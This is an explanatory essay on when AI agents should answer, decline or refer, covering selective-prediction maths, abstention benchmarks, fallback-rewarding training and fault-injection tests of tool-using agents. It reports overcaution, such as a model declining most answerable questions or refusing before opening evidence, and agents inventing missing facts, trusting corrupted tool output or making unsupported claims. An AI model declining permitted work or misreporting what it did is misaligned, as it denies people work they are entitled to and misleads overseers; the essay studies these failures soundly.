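Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests and would get 800 right if it answered them all. If it instead uses a confidence score to decline the 200 requests with the lowest scores, 40 of which it would have got right, it gets 760 of the remaining 800 right and makes 40 errors instead of 200. If a right answer earns one point, an error earns none and a declined request earns $c$ points, answering everything scores 800 and declining scores $760+200c$. Declining therefore scores higher only if $c$ exceeds 0.2, which is the success rate the agent would have had on the declined requests (40 out of 200).

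That comparison treats the 200 requests as a block. The agent might have had a 35% chance on half of them and a 5% chance on the other half. If its score can separate the two halves, it can decline only the worse one.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Value if $c=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 800 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 800 |
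| Decline the worst 100 | 795 | 105 | 100 | 90% | 11.7% | 820 |
| Decline the worst 200 | 760 | 40 | 200 | 80% | 5% | 810 |

With $c$ at 0.25, declining all 200 requests beats answering everything, but the agent should have answered 100 of them, because its 35% chance of success was above the threshold. An operator who checks only that declining is better than never declining can end up with a system that declines too much.

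Researchers call the error rate among answered cases the risk. For a confidence score $s_i$, an outcome $y_i$ (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and a cut-off $\tau$:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}$$

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every cut-off. In the example, risk is 20% at full coverage and 5% at 80% coverage. If the score were unrelated to whether the agent failed, risk would stay at 20% however many requests the agent declined. A score that perfectly separated failures from successes would let the agent decline exactly the 200 failures and reach zero risk at 80% coverage.

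The curve helps an operator that has not yet settled on a value for $c$. If one system has lower risk than another at every level of coverage, it is the better choice for any $c$. If the curves cross, the operator has to decide what a fallback is worth before choosing between them.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for language models, in effect set $c$ to zero. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any chance of being right justifies a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading helps explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements.

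Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers use benchmark scores to choose among models and training methods. If two models have the same knowledge, but one always guesses when unsure and the other says it doesn't know, the guesser ranks higher because some of its guesses are right and it loses no points for the wrong ones. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

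They propose changing the scoring of these benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence target $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". The expected score of an answer is then

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ exceeds $t$. This is the threshold rule on a different scale. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. Some examinations for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question because otherwise no model could be best in general. A bold model would win under a mild hidden penalty and a cautious one under a harsh one.

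*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On plain accuracy, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines and makes far fewer errors, and it ranks higher when the questions state how the grader will treat errors and abstentions. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models, in which each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

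Other work mostly accepts the argument about incentives but questions how much new scoring would achieve. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists further causes of overconfidence, including training on human ratings that favour confident answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a random guess beats declining on any multiple-choice question, even if the model knows nothing relevant, but that on an open question the model needs at least some relevant knowledge for guessing to be better. The incentive to guess on an open question can be tiny, since a random guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average. The paper also suggests that new scoring would change training directly only where developers train on the benchmark.

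*I-CALM* (2026) leaves the benchmarks unchanged and states the payoffs in the instructions to a model already in use, which a shop could do today. But the approach depends on how well the model can judge its own chances of success, and the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated theirs on programming tasks. If told to proceed only when their chances were above 50%, they would probably still have attempted many of the tasks they failed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three outcomes do not distinguish large errors from small ones, which a shop that sells both lamps and sofas would have to do.

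### How often models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025), the broadest evaluation of abstention, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting necessary facts from mathematics and science problems.

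Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. They also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and the F1 score, which combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did 24% worse at abstaining, on average, than comparable models without it. They often made up the missing facts, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Allowing more reasoning generally raised accuracy on answerable problems but made abstention worse. A carefully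 written instruction helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions can solve the problem.

The models in that test included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, and developers do not appear to have published AbstentionBench scores for the leading models of 2026. Small differences in score would mean little, because a language model decides whether each response counts as an abstention, and it sometimes disagrees with human annotators. Kirichenko and colleagues report 88% agreement on a sample, while *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, reports 82.3%. The finding about size may not hold everywhere, since Liu and colleagues found that larger models tended to decline unsolvable mathematical problems more often.

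*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) adds some newer support for the finding about reasoning. It tested six models as robot planners, using 6,069 pictures paired with instructions that called for abstention. The models declined between 9.2% and 39.0% of the instructions, and GPT-5.4 models declined less often when they put more effort into reasoning. On average, the six models declined 41.3% of instructions about an object missing from the picture, but only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. The request to refund "the blue lamp" is ambiguous in the same way, so the shop should not rely on its agent to stop and ask.

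*EARS* (2026) criticises abstention benchmarks for assuming a fixed task, because a system's own limits can also make a request unanswerable. The sofa case is an example, since another shop's agent could settle the same message without help if that shop had a rule for closed cards. A benchmark can therefore help a shop choose a model, but the shop has to write its own test cases to find out whether its agent declines what it should.

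### Declining too often

If recall were the only measure, a system that declined everything would get a perfect score. A system declines too often when it declines cases on which its chance of success exceeds $c$. To measure this, a tester needs to know how the system would have done on the cases it declined.

*FinCutBench* (2026) asked five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial matters from January to September 2026, three times each. In the first condition the models had to choose one of four answers, and in the second they could also choose "I don't know". The last two columns of the table show scores in points per 100 questions, calculated by applying the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed to the published rates for the second condition.

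| Model | Right when forced to choose | Declined when allowed | Right among answers given | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 3.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 6.4 | −18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 6.2 | −31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | 2.5 | −56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 1.5 | −138 |

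GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was right on 98.4% of the questions it answered, but it answered fewer than four in a hundred. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figure would not know how often it declined. It is the only model with a positive score under the harsh penalty. Under the mild one, it would have scored 7.6 by answering everything, more than any of the five models scored when allowed to decline. By abstaining on about 96 of every 100 questions, it gave up about 50 right answers, so its caution is worthwhile only if an abstention is worth more than about 0.52 of a right answer.

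Astra was also the most cautious of eight models in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science. It declined 63.0% of questions whose correct answer was among the options, while the Claude models declined 36% to 49% and GPT-5.6 Terra declined none. These rates don't prove that Astra declined too often, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to decline even when the answer is listed. But when the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models differed far more in how readily they declined than in how well they detected that no option was right.

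On some tasks, models decline before they have examined the evidence properly. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about changes in land over four decades, using satellite images they could open with software tools. On answerable questions that required recognising something in the images, Astra declined in 38.8% of runs, typically after two tool calls, and in 95% of those refusals it had not opened an image. Claude Opus 5.5 declined in only 4.2% of runs on the same questions. On the 12 questions with insufficient evidence, Astra correctly declined in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35 of 36. Astra's extra abstentions therefore gained it very little here, although 12 questions is a small sample.

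In other systems, more caution helps with unanswerable questions but reduces accuracy on answerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions with pictures, alone and in a chain of cooperating agents. The chain raised its success on unanswerable questions from 53% to 91% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 66% to 46%. A shop whose requests are almost all answerable would probably lose more than it gained from the chain, unless its errors were very expensive. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds would hide this loss, because the chain would score higher overall.

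### Training a model to fall back

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, this scoring rewards guessing, as benchmarks do. In October 2026, Arora and colleagues proposed GracefulRL, a method that scores a success 1, a fallback $c$ and an error 0. A fallback could be saying "I don't know", restoring a database to its earlier state or passing the task to another model.

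The obvious approach is to maximise the average reward, $p_S+c\,p_F$, where $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The standard technique, a policy gradient, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise this average. Arora and colleagues tried this in a maze game, in which a small neural network could search for the goal or take an easy path to a safe square. With $c=0.4$, two common versions of the technique trained the network to go to the safe square every time, and with $c=0.1$, one of them trained it never to go there.

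This collapse has a simple cause. Early in training, the network rarely reaches the goal, so a certain 0.4 really is better than an attempt. The threshold rule is right for a system with fixed skills, but a learner that follows it stops practising. It also has trouble starting again, because the gradient of the average reward is

$$(1-c)\,p_S\,g_S-c\,p_E\,g_E$$

where $g_S$ and $g_E$ are the directions in parameter space that make success and error more likely. Once the model nearly always falls back, $p_S$ and $p_E$ are both close to zero, and the updates become too small to change its behaviour.

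GracefulRL maximises a different quantity:

$$J=(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as successes become rare, which maintains the pressure to succeed. The second penalises errors but not fallbacks. The algorithm makes several attempts at each task and gives successes more weight when they are rare. Suppose 32 attempts with $c=0.4$ produce 2 successes, 18 fallbacks and 12 errors. Leaving aside a smoothing term and the subtraction of the average, each success gets a weight of $0.6/2+0.4/20=0.32$ and each fallback gets $0.4/20=0.02$. A success therefore counts 16 times as much as a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the plain reward.

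This remedy can still fail. Arora and colleagues proved that the exact gradient does not vanish under certain technical conditions, but training has to estimate that gradient from a limited number of attempts. In the maze with $c=0.8$, the network still collapsed into always falling back when it made 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not when it made 64.

They then trained small language models on mathematical problems, adding a sentence that told the model how cautious to be. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting ($c=0.8$) reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. That is a very good trade-off, but at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong. Its original success rate was at most 20.9%, so at the cautious setting it answered at most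 17.8% of problems correctly and 8.9% incorrectly. A model that answered only when its chance of being right exceeded 80% would get fewer than a fifth of its answers wrong on average.

The objective itself may account for part of this gap, because it does not reproduce the threshold rule. Consider a policy that can choose only how often to attempt a task, with a fixed chance of success $q$. If it makes an attempt in a share $a$ of cases, then $p_S=aq$ and $p_E=a(1-q)$, so that

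$$J(a)=(1-c)\log(aq)+c\log\big(1-a(1-q)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1-c}{a}=\frac{c(1-q)}{1-a(1-q)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{1-c}{1-q}$$

This share reaches 1 when $q=c$, so the policy always attempts the task when $q$ is at least $c$, in line with the threshold rule. When $q$ is lower, the rule is to fall back every time, but the policy still attempts the task in a share $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of cases. With $c=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, that share is a quarter. The policy then succeeds in 5% of cases, fails in 20% and falls back in 75%, for an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.8 for always falling back.

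Below the threshold, the error rate $a(1-q)$ always equals $1-c$. For hard tasks, $c$ therefore acts more like a limit on the error rate than the value of a fallback. The extra attempts help a model that is still learning, but a shop would not want its agent to guess on a quarter of the hard refunds. A real model can do better than this simplified policy because it can examine its own reasoning before deciding whether to answer, which may be why the AIME error rate was below 20%. The shop could also add an explicit threshold after training if it had a usable confidence score.

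Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares and loses on hitting a mine. This is closer to the refund agent's work, because the player cannot take back a wrong move. With $c=0.5$, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained without a reward for fallback won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. The researchers suspect that learning to play safely led the model to positions from which it could win more easily. With $c=0.25$, however, the model won 66.0% of games, slightly fewer than without the reward, so an operator cannot assume that caution will raise the success rate.

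Some of the training carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the mathematics model had an F1 score of 0.677 at its most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of similar size. But Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or other agents on long tasks, and their language models had at most 4 billion parameters. It is also unclear how often developers need the new objective. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that the ordinary method could work in the maze as long as the fallback reward stayed below the network's current success rate.

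### Referring a case to a person

When the fallback is a member of staff, its value varies from case to case, because people make mistakes and their time costs money. Let $h$ be the chance that the employee settles the case correctly, and let $k$ be the cost of the employee's time on the scale where a success is worth 1. A referral is then worth $h-k$, and the agent should refer the case when

$$h-k>q$$

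In learning to defer, researchers train a system to make this comparison. The system needs data on the people's accuracy as well as its own.

Low confidence is therefore not a sufficient reason to refer. The agent may have only a 70% chance of correctly calculating the refund on a partly returned order with a gift card and a foreign currency. If a hurried employee would be right 65% of the time, a referral costs money and makes a wrong refund more likely. For the sofa, the agent might have a 60% chance of being right, while an employee who can telephone both former partners might have a 95% chance. With $k$ at 0.1, the referral is worth 0.85, so the agent should make it.

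The shop can estimate $h$ from past cases, but using its staff's overall record will probably make the estimate too high. Before the agent arrived, staff handled every request, including the easy ones, and may have got 97% right. Now they see only the cases that the agent refers, which are harder on average. The shop should measure their accuracy on those cases, separately for each kind of request if there are enough cases.

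A good referral also saves work. *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores models both on whether they refuse and on whether they follow a refusal with a useful clarification. If the referral notes that the original card is closed and that two people may have a claim to the money, the employee doesn't have to read the whole conversation.

Staff workload can considerably change how well referral works. If the agent in the earlier example refers its 200 doubtful requests to staff who settle 90% of them correctly, the shop gets 940 of the 1,000 requests right, compared with 800 if the agent answers them all. At ten minutes each, the referrals take about 33 hours of work. If the staff have only 20 hours, they can handle 120 cases properly and the other 80 have to wait. If they rush through all 200 and their accuracy falls to 60%, the shop gets 880 right, and 80 of its 120 errors come from people.

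When staff are limited, the agent should refer the cases where a person would improve the outcome most, ranked by $h-q$ multiplied by the money at stake. It could attempt the cheapest of the remaining refunds and tell the other customers to expect a delay. A delay is tolerable for a refund, but not when a car needs its driver to take over within seconds. A fixed confidence threshold does not adjust to staff capacity. If requests double before Christmas, so will referrals, and the shop will have to add staff, accept longer queues or change the threshold.

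## How performance degrades when inputs, tools or services fail

An AI agent can also fail on an easy request because a tool or service it depends on has failed or changed. Suppose a customer asks a refund agent for her money back on one lamp, gives the order number and paid with a card that still works. The agent should handle this easily, but the order database may take a minute to respond, the payment service may reject every call, or a software update may have moved the payer's name to a different field. Tests in which every tool works normally don't measure how the agent handles these problems.

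### Degradation curves

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity of a fault, such as the share of tool calls that fail, the delay before a reply or the amount of noise in a photograph. Suppose two refund agents both settle 90% of requests correctly when everything works. As the share of failed database calls rises to 10%, 20% and 30%, the first agent's success rate falls to 80%, 70% and 60%. The second agent's rate falls only to 89% and then 87%, before dropping to 30%. A tester who tried only a 20% fault rate would choose the second agent and miss its sudden drop at the higher fault rate.

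A gradual decline in the success rate is usually safer than a sudden drop, because staff have a chance to notice it and step in. An operator can tolerate a sudden drop if it knows how much disruption causes it and switches the agent off well before that point. Graceful degradation also requires the loss of function to be visible. If the first agent makes a wrong payment for each task it can no longer complete correctly, its decline is dangerous even though it is gradual.

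The best-known tests of this kind come from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies common damage such as blur and noise to photographs at several levels of severity. It covers everyday damage rather than the worst-case changes an attacker would design. Image classifiers became much more accurate on clean images between AlexNet (2012) and the later ResNet family, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in their robustness to corruption relative to that accuracy.

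Evaluating an agent requires a separate curve of performance against fault rate for each kind of fault, because the kind matters as much as the rate. An agent that copes well when 20% of database calls time out may do badly when 20% of them return the wrong customer's record.

### How fault injection works

Real faults are too rare and irregular to wait for, so testers cause them deliberately. This is called fault injection, and engineers used it on computer hardware and cloud services long before they used it on language models. The tester chooses where the fault enters, its type, how long it lasts and how often it occurs.

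Testers usually inject faults between the agent and its tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a program that does this for agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The program intercepts each tool call and uses a fault profile and a seeded random number to determine whether to interfere. It can forward the call unchanged, delay it, return an error or alter the real tool's reply, and it logs what it did. Testers do not need to modify the agent or the tools. They can also inject faults elsewhere. AgentChaos, a testing tool from 2026, corrupts the replies that an agent receives from its language model, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfere with messages between cooperating agents.

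The type of fault largely determines whether the agent receives any warning:

| Type of fault | Example at the shop | Warning to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The payment service never replies | Yes, but the payment may still have gone through |
| Explicit error | The order database refuses access | Yes |
| Malformed reply | The order record breaks off halfway | Usually |
| Changed format | Amounts arrive in cents, no longer in dollars | Only if something checks the amount |
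| Stale data | A record omits this morning's refund | No |
| Plausible but wrong data | The payer field contains the delivery name | No |

A fault's persistence determines which responses can work. A transient fault clears by itself, so retrying is often enough. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone fixes the cause, and an intermittent fault comes and goes.

The rate has a larger effect than it first appears to, because most tasks take several steps. If each step has an independent probability $p$ of a fault, the chance that a task of $n$ steps meets at least one is

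$$P(\text{at least one fault})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If each call fails independently 20% of the time, the chance that a five-call task hits at least one failure is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. With a 5% failure rate, it is still 23%. Real faults often come in clusters, which affect fewer tasks but affect each one more. If the database is down for a fifth of the day, a fifth of calls fail, but they belong to roughly a fifth of the tasks, and each of those tasks hits repeated failures.

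The tester then runs the same tasks with and without faults and compares the results. Iannillo and colleagues also ran every task through their program with the faults switched off to check that the interception itself did no harm.

### The fault-robustness ratio and its flaw

The simplest summary of such a test is the fault-robustness ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{accuracy without faults}}$$

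One way to measure an agent's tolerance of faults is to divide its accuracy under faults by its normal accuracy. An agent that resolves 90% of requests normally and 72% under faults has a ratio of 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues use such a ratio in their work on agent reliability, and Iannillo and colleagues calculate a similar one from quality scores. The ratio separates tolerance of faults from general ability, so a poor agent can still score higher than a good one. An agent that falls from 30% to 27% has a ratio of 0.9.

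The ratio's worse defect, for safe failure, is that it does not distinguish fallbacks from errors, and neither do the success rates it is built from. During a fault, a fallback is often the best possible outcome. Suppose two agents each settle 90 of 100 lamp refunds when everything works, and the tester then injects faults. As in the earlier example, the shop saves $5 of staff time on each correct refund, loses $20 on each wrong one and values a referral at zero.

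| Agent | Successes | Fallbacks | Errors | Fault-robustness ratio | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when a tool fails | 54 | 44 | 2 | 0.60 | $230 |
| Carries on regardless | 63 | 7 | 30 | 0.70 | −$285 |

The agent with the better ratio loses money for the shop, so a tester has to count successes, fallbacks and errors separately at every fault level.

Some benchmarks give credit for stopping. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) records separately whether the agent reached the requested result and whether it acted correctly under the task's rules. An agent that has lost its authorisation can score as correct by refusing to act, while an agent that completes the task but repeats a payment scores as incorrect. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) count an orderly stop as a success when a permanent fault leaves no way to reach the goal.

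### What the main studies found

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Software checked the final state of each task, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking. The study compared ReAct, a design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step for the model to review its failures. With faults in roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls, success fell by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 visible faults, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that reflection may make the effects of faults worse, though a gap of that size could easily be chance.

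The comparison of fault types is even weaker. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with only timeouts and 93.75% with only rate-limit errors, which a service returns when a client makes too many requests. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs. *ReliabilityBench* defines four fault levels, but Gupta tested only two, no faults and medium faults, so the results can't show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly as faults increase.

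Iannillo and colleagues found far more damage. To learn what goes wrong with MCP tools, they first collected discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public tool repositories, used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 of the threads, and had people check a sample. They then built a mix of faults in the same proportions as the reported ones: 71.2% explicit errors, 19.1% wrong or malformed data, and 9.7% delays or missing replies. Of the faults in the mix, 91.3% were permanent.

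The researchers tested two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in three agent frameworks, the software that runs the loop of model and tool calls. Another language model scored task completion out of 10, and under faults the average score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Yet 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. An operator who tracked only the share of finished runs would have seen a small dip and missed most of the decline in quality. The drop in score also varied by task, from 19% for converting units to 97% for a task that relied on live data about games.

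Differences in how long the faults lasted probably explain much of the gap between these two studies. About 70% of the faults in Gupta's medium mix were of kinds that a retry can clear. Iannillo and colleagues used almost entirely permanent faults, and only 9 of the 1,905 that occurred in their tests were transient or intermittent. Neither mix is a good estimate of the faults a shop would meet. People file public reports about faults they can reproduce, so brief glitches are rare in those reports even if they are common in practice. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress test.

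#### Larger models and better arrangements

In the Iannillo paper, subtitled "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its normal score under faults than the 20-billion-parameter one, and it finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%). But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or disadvantage from size. Both models come from one family, and they scored about equally without faults, so the tasks may have been too easy for size to matter. The larger model also wrote longer outputs within the same limited memory for text, and most of its unfinished runs timed out.

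Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks with faults at fixed points. Larger models did tolerate faults better, but fault tolerance improved with size 3.66 times more slowly than performance on the same kind of task without faults. The two studies are compatible if size helps fault tolerance only a little. In that case, a shop that buys a stronger model should expect a gain on ordinary refunds and a much smaller one during an outage.

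The design of the system around the model may matter more than the model itself. In the Iannillo tests, agents built with the LangChain framework lost less performance than the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because agents built with one of the other frameworks made many more tool calls and so met more faults. AgentChaos tested five agent systems with four language models, and the systems' robustness ranking was consistent whichever model they used. Persistent faults could cancel the advantage of a good design.

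Zhou and colleagues found a more specific reason for such differences when they ran groups of cooperating agents more than 29,000 times and disturbed the messages between them. Groups with a "flat" layout completed 53.0% of tasks under faults, while groups that passed work along a chain or through a hierarchy completed just over 3%. Switching to the flat layout recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed tasks, while switching the language model recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. Nearly all the benefit appeared when a fault hit the final handover of evidence, because the last agent in the flat layout could obtain the evidence by another path. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a payment check that reads the payer's name from the card company as well as from the order database. This would not help if both sources took the name from the same faulty record.

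### Silent failures

An error message from a tool at least gives the agent a reason to change course, while a wrong payee in a valid record does not. ToolMaze tests this difference with visible faults, such as a "not found" error, and silent ones, such as a negative stock count in an otherwise normal reply. Some faults affect only the first call, and others persist. The table shows success rates for two of the models, first with standard instructions and then with instructions that mention possible tool failures.

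| Model and instructions | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with warning | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

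The results for silent, temporary faults are striking because the models only had to doubt the first value and call the tool again to get the right one. Zhu, Ma and colleagues blame excessive trust in tool outputs and conclude that prompting does not solve the problem. That conclusion is fair, since every score with a silent fault remains far below the score without one. But the warning raised Gemini's success on silent, temporary faults more than sixfold, and developers could add a similar one to their own agents' instructions with almost no effort.

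Other tests show the same pattern. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve types of fault, ten times each. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten trials for each type of tool-execution fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each type that affected data quality. Among the failures that Zhou and colleagues could trace completely, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. When part of a message was missing, the share was 76.2%. A shortened message can still be readable, and the receiving agent has no way to know that a sentence about the closed card is missing.

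Silent faults are also hard to diagnose afterwards. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gave language models the records of faulty runs and asked which of ten fault types had occurred. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 10% for uniform random guessing. AgentChaos reports 4.3% accuracy in diagnosing truncated replies, which were among the most harmful faults it injected. A fault's severity at its source was a poor predictor of the harm it did.

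One remedy is to make silent faults visible. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests software that checks whether a tool's result has an expected property. If it doesn't, the software attaches a note that names the problem and the tools that could help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that this raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. At the shop, a monitor could compare the payee with the cardholder or reject any refund larger than the original price. These checks would catch the switched name fields and the amounts in cents, but not a stale record that looks normal.

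Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, propose measuring this problem by the silent failure rate, the share of completed outputs that contain errors the system did not detect. Their own system reached a rate of zero with a checking step. They had designed both the faults and the system, so the result mainly shows that checks can work when they fit the faults. To measure its own rate, a shop needs people to examine a sample of refunds that its logs record as successful.

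### Tests that remove something the task needs

A tester can make a task impossible by removing a tool, file or image it requires, then count every confident answer as an error without judging its content. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test of this kind that asked questions about charts with the charts removed. Its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but the test is simple enough for any buyer to copy.

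Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, apply a similar idea to tools. In each of their 100 tasks, a required tool has already failed in a fixed way, and the agent has to report to the user. Some versions of the task add pressure from the user. The researchers check whether the agent claims anything it has no evidence for. Agents made far fewer unsupported reports under a policy that required evidence for claims, and they still gave useful responses at a high rate. But every task involved a failed tool, so the test doesn't show whether the policy would make an agent too hesitant when its tools work.

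Agents can also fail when all their inputs and tools are available. *ToolFailBench* (2026) covers four such failures: skipping a necessary tool, ignoring a tool's output, inventing that output, and calling a tool unnecessarily. The best of 19 models avoided all four in 86.33% of cases. The benchmark uses single exchanges and does not cover online shops, so a refund agent's rate could be quite different.

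A scoring method can accidentally reward an agent for answering from memory instead of using its tools. In one of the runs that Iannillo and colleagues examined, an agent converted every unit from memory and never consulted the conversion tool. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. This happened in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and in 21 of the matching runs without them, so the faults did not cause most of these cases. Memory is often good enough for converting miles to kilometres, but a model has to look up what a customer paid for a recent order.

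The shop can build its own version of this test in an hour. It could disconnect the order database and then ask the agent for a refund, attach an empty file instead of a photograph of the damage, or withdraw the agent's permission to make payments. In each case, the agent passes if no money is paid out and the customer and staff learn what is missing.

### Retries

Retrying a failed call is the simplest response and works well for transient faults. If a task has five steps and each attempt at a step has an independent 20% chance of a fault, one retry per step cuts the share of tasks with an unresolved fault from 67% to 18%, and two retries cut it to 4%. Retrying after a permanent fault only wastes time. Retries can also worsen an overload, because an overloaded payment service, for example, receives every failed request again. A well-designed client therefore waits longer after each attempt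 and stops after a fixed number.

Woo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. If a service is temporarily unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If the error message names an empty field, the agent should fill it in and try again. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Models often choose the wrong response. After a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Restating the error in a new message, with a sentence of guidance, raised ToolMaze success on visible faults by 10 to 14 percentage points, but gave no measurable gain on a benchmark that mixed visible and silent faults.

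Suresh Babu and Agrawal compared strategies for handling faults, with the same limit on attempts for each. With a single attempt, the success rate was 85.3% for blind retries, 88.2% for starting again with a new plan, and 94.0% for choosing the response according to the type of fault. The faults were simulated and had clear categories, and an agent in a real shop would sometimes misjudge the type.

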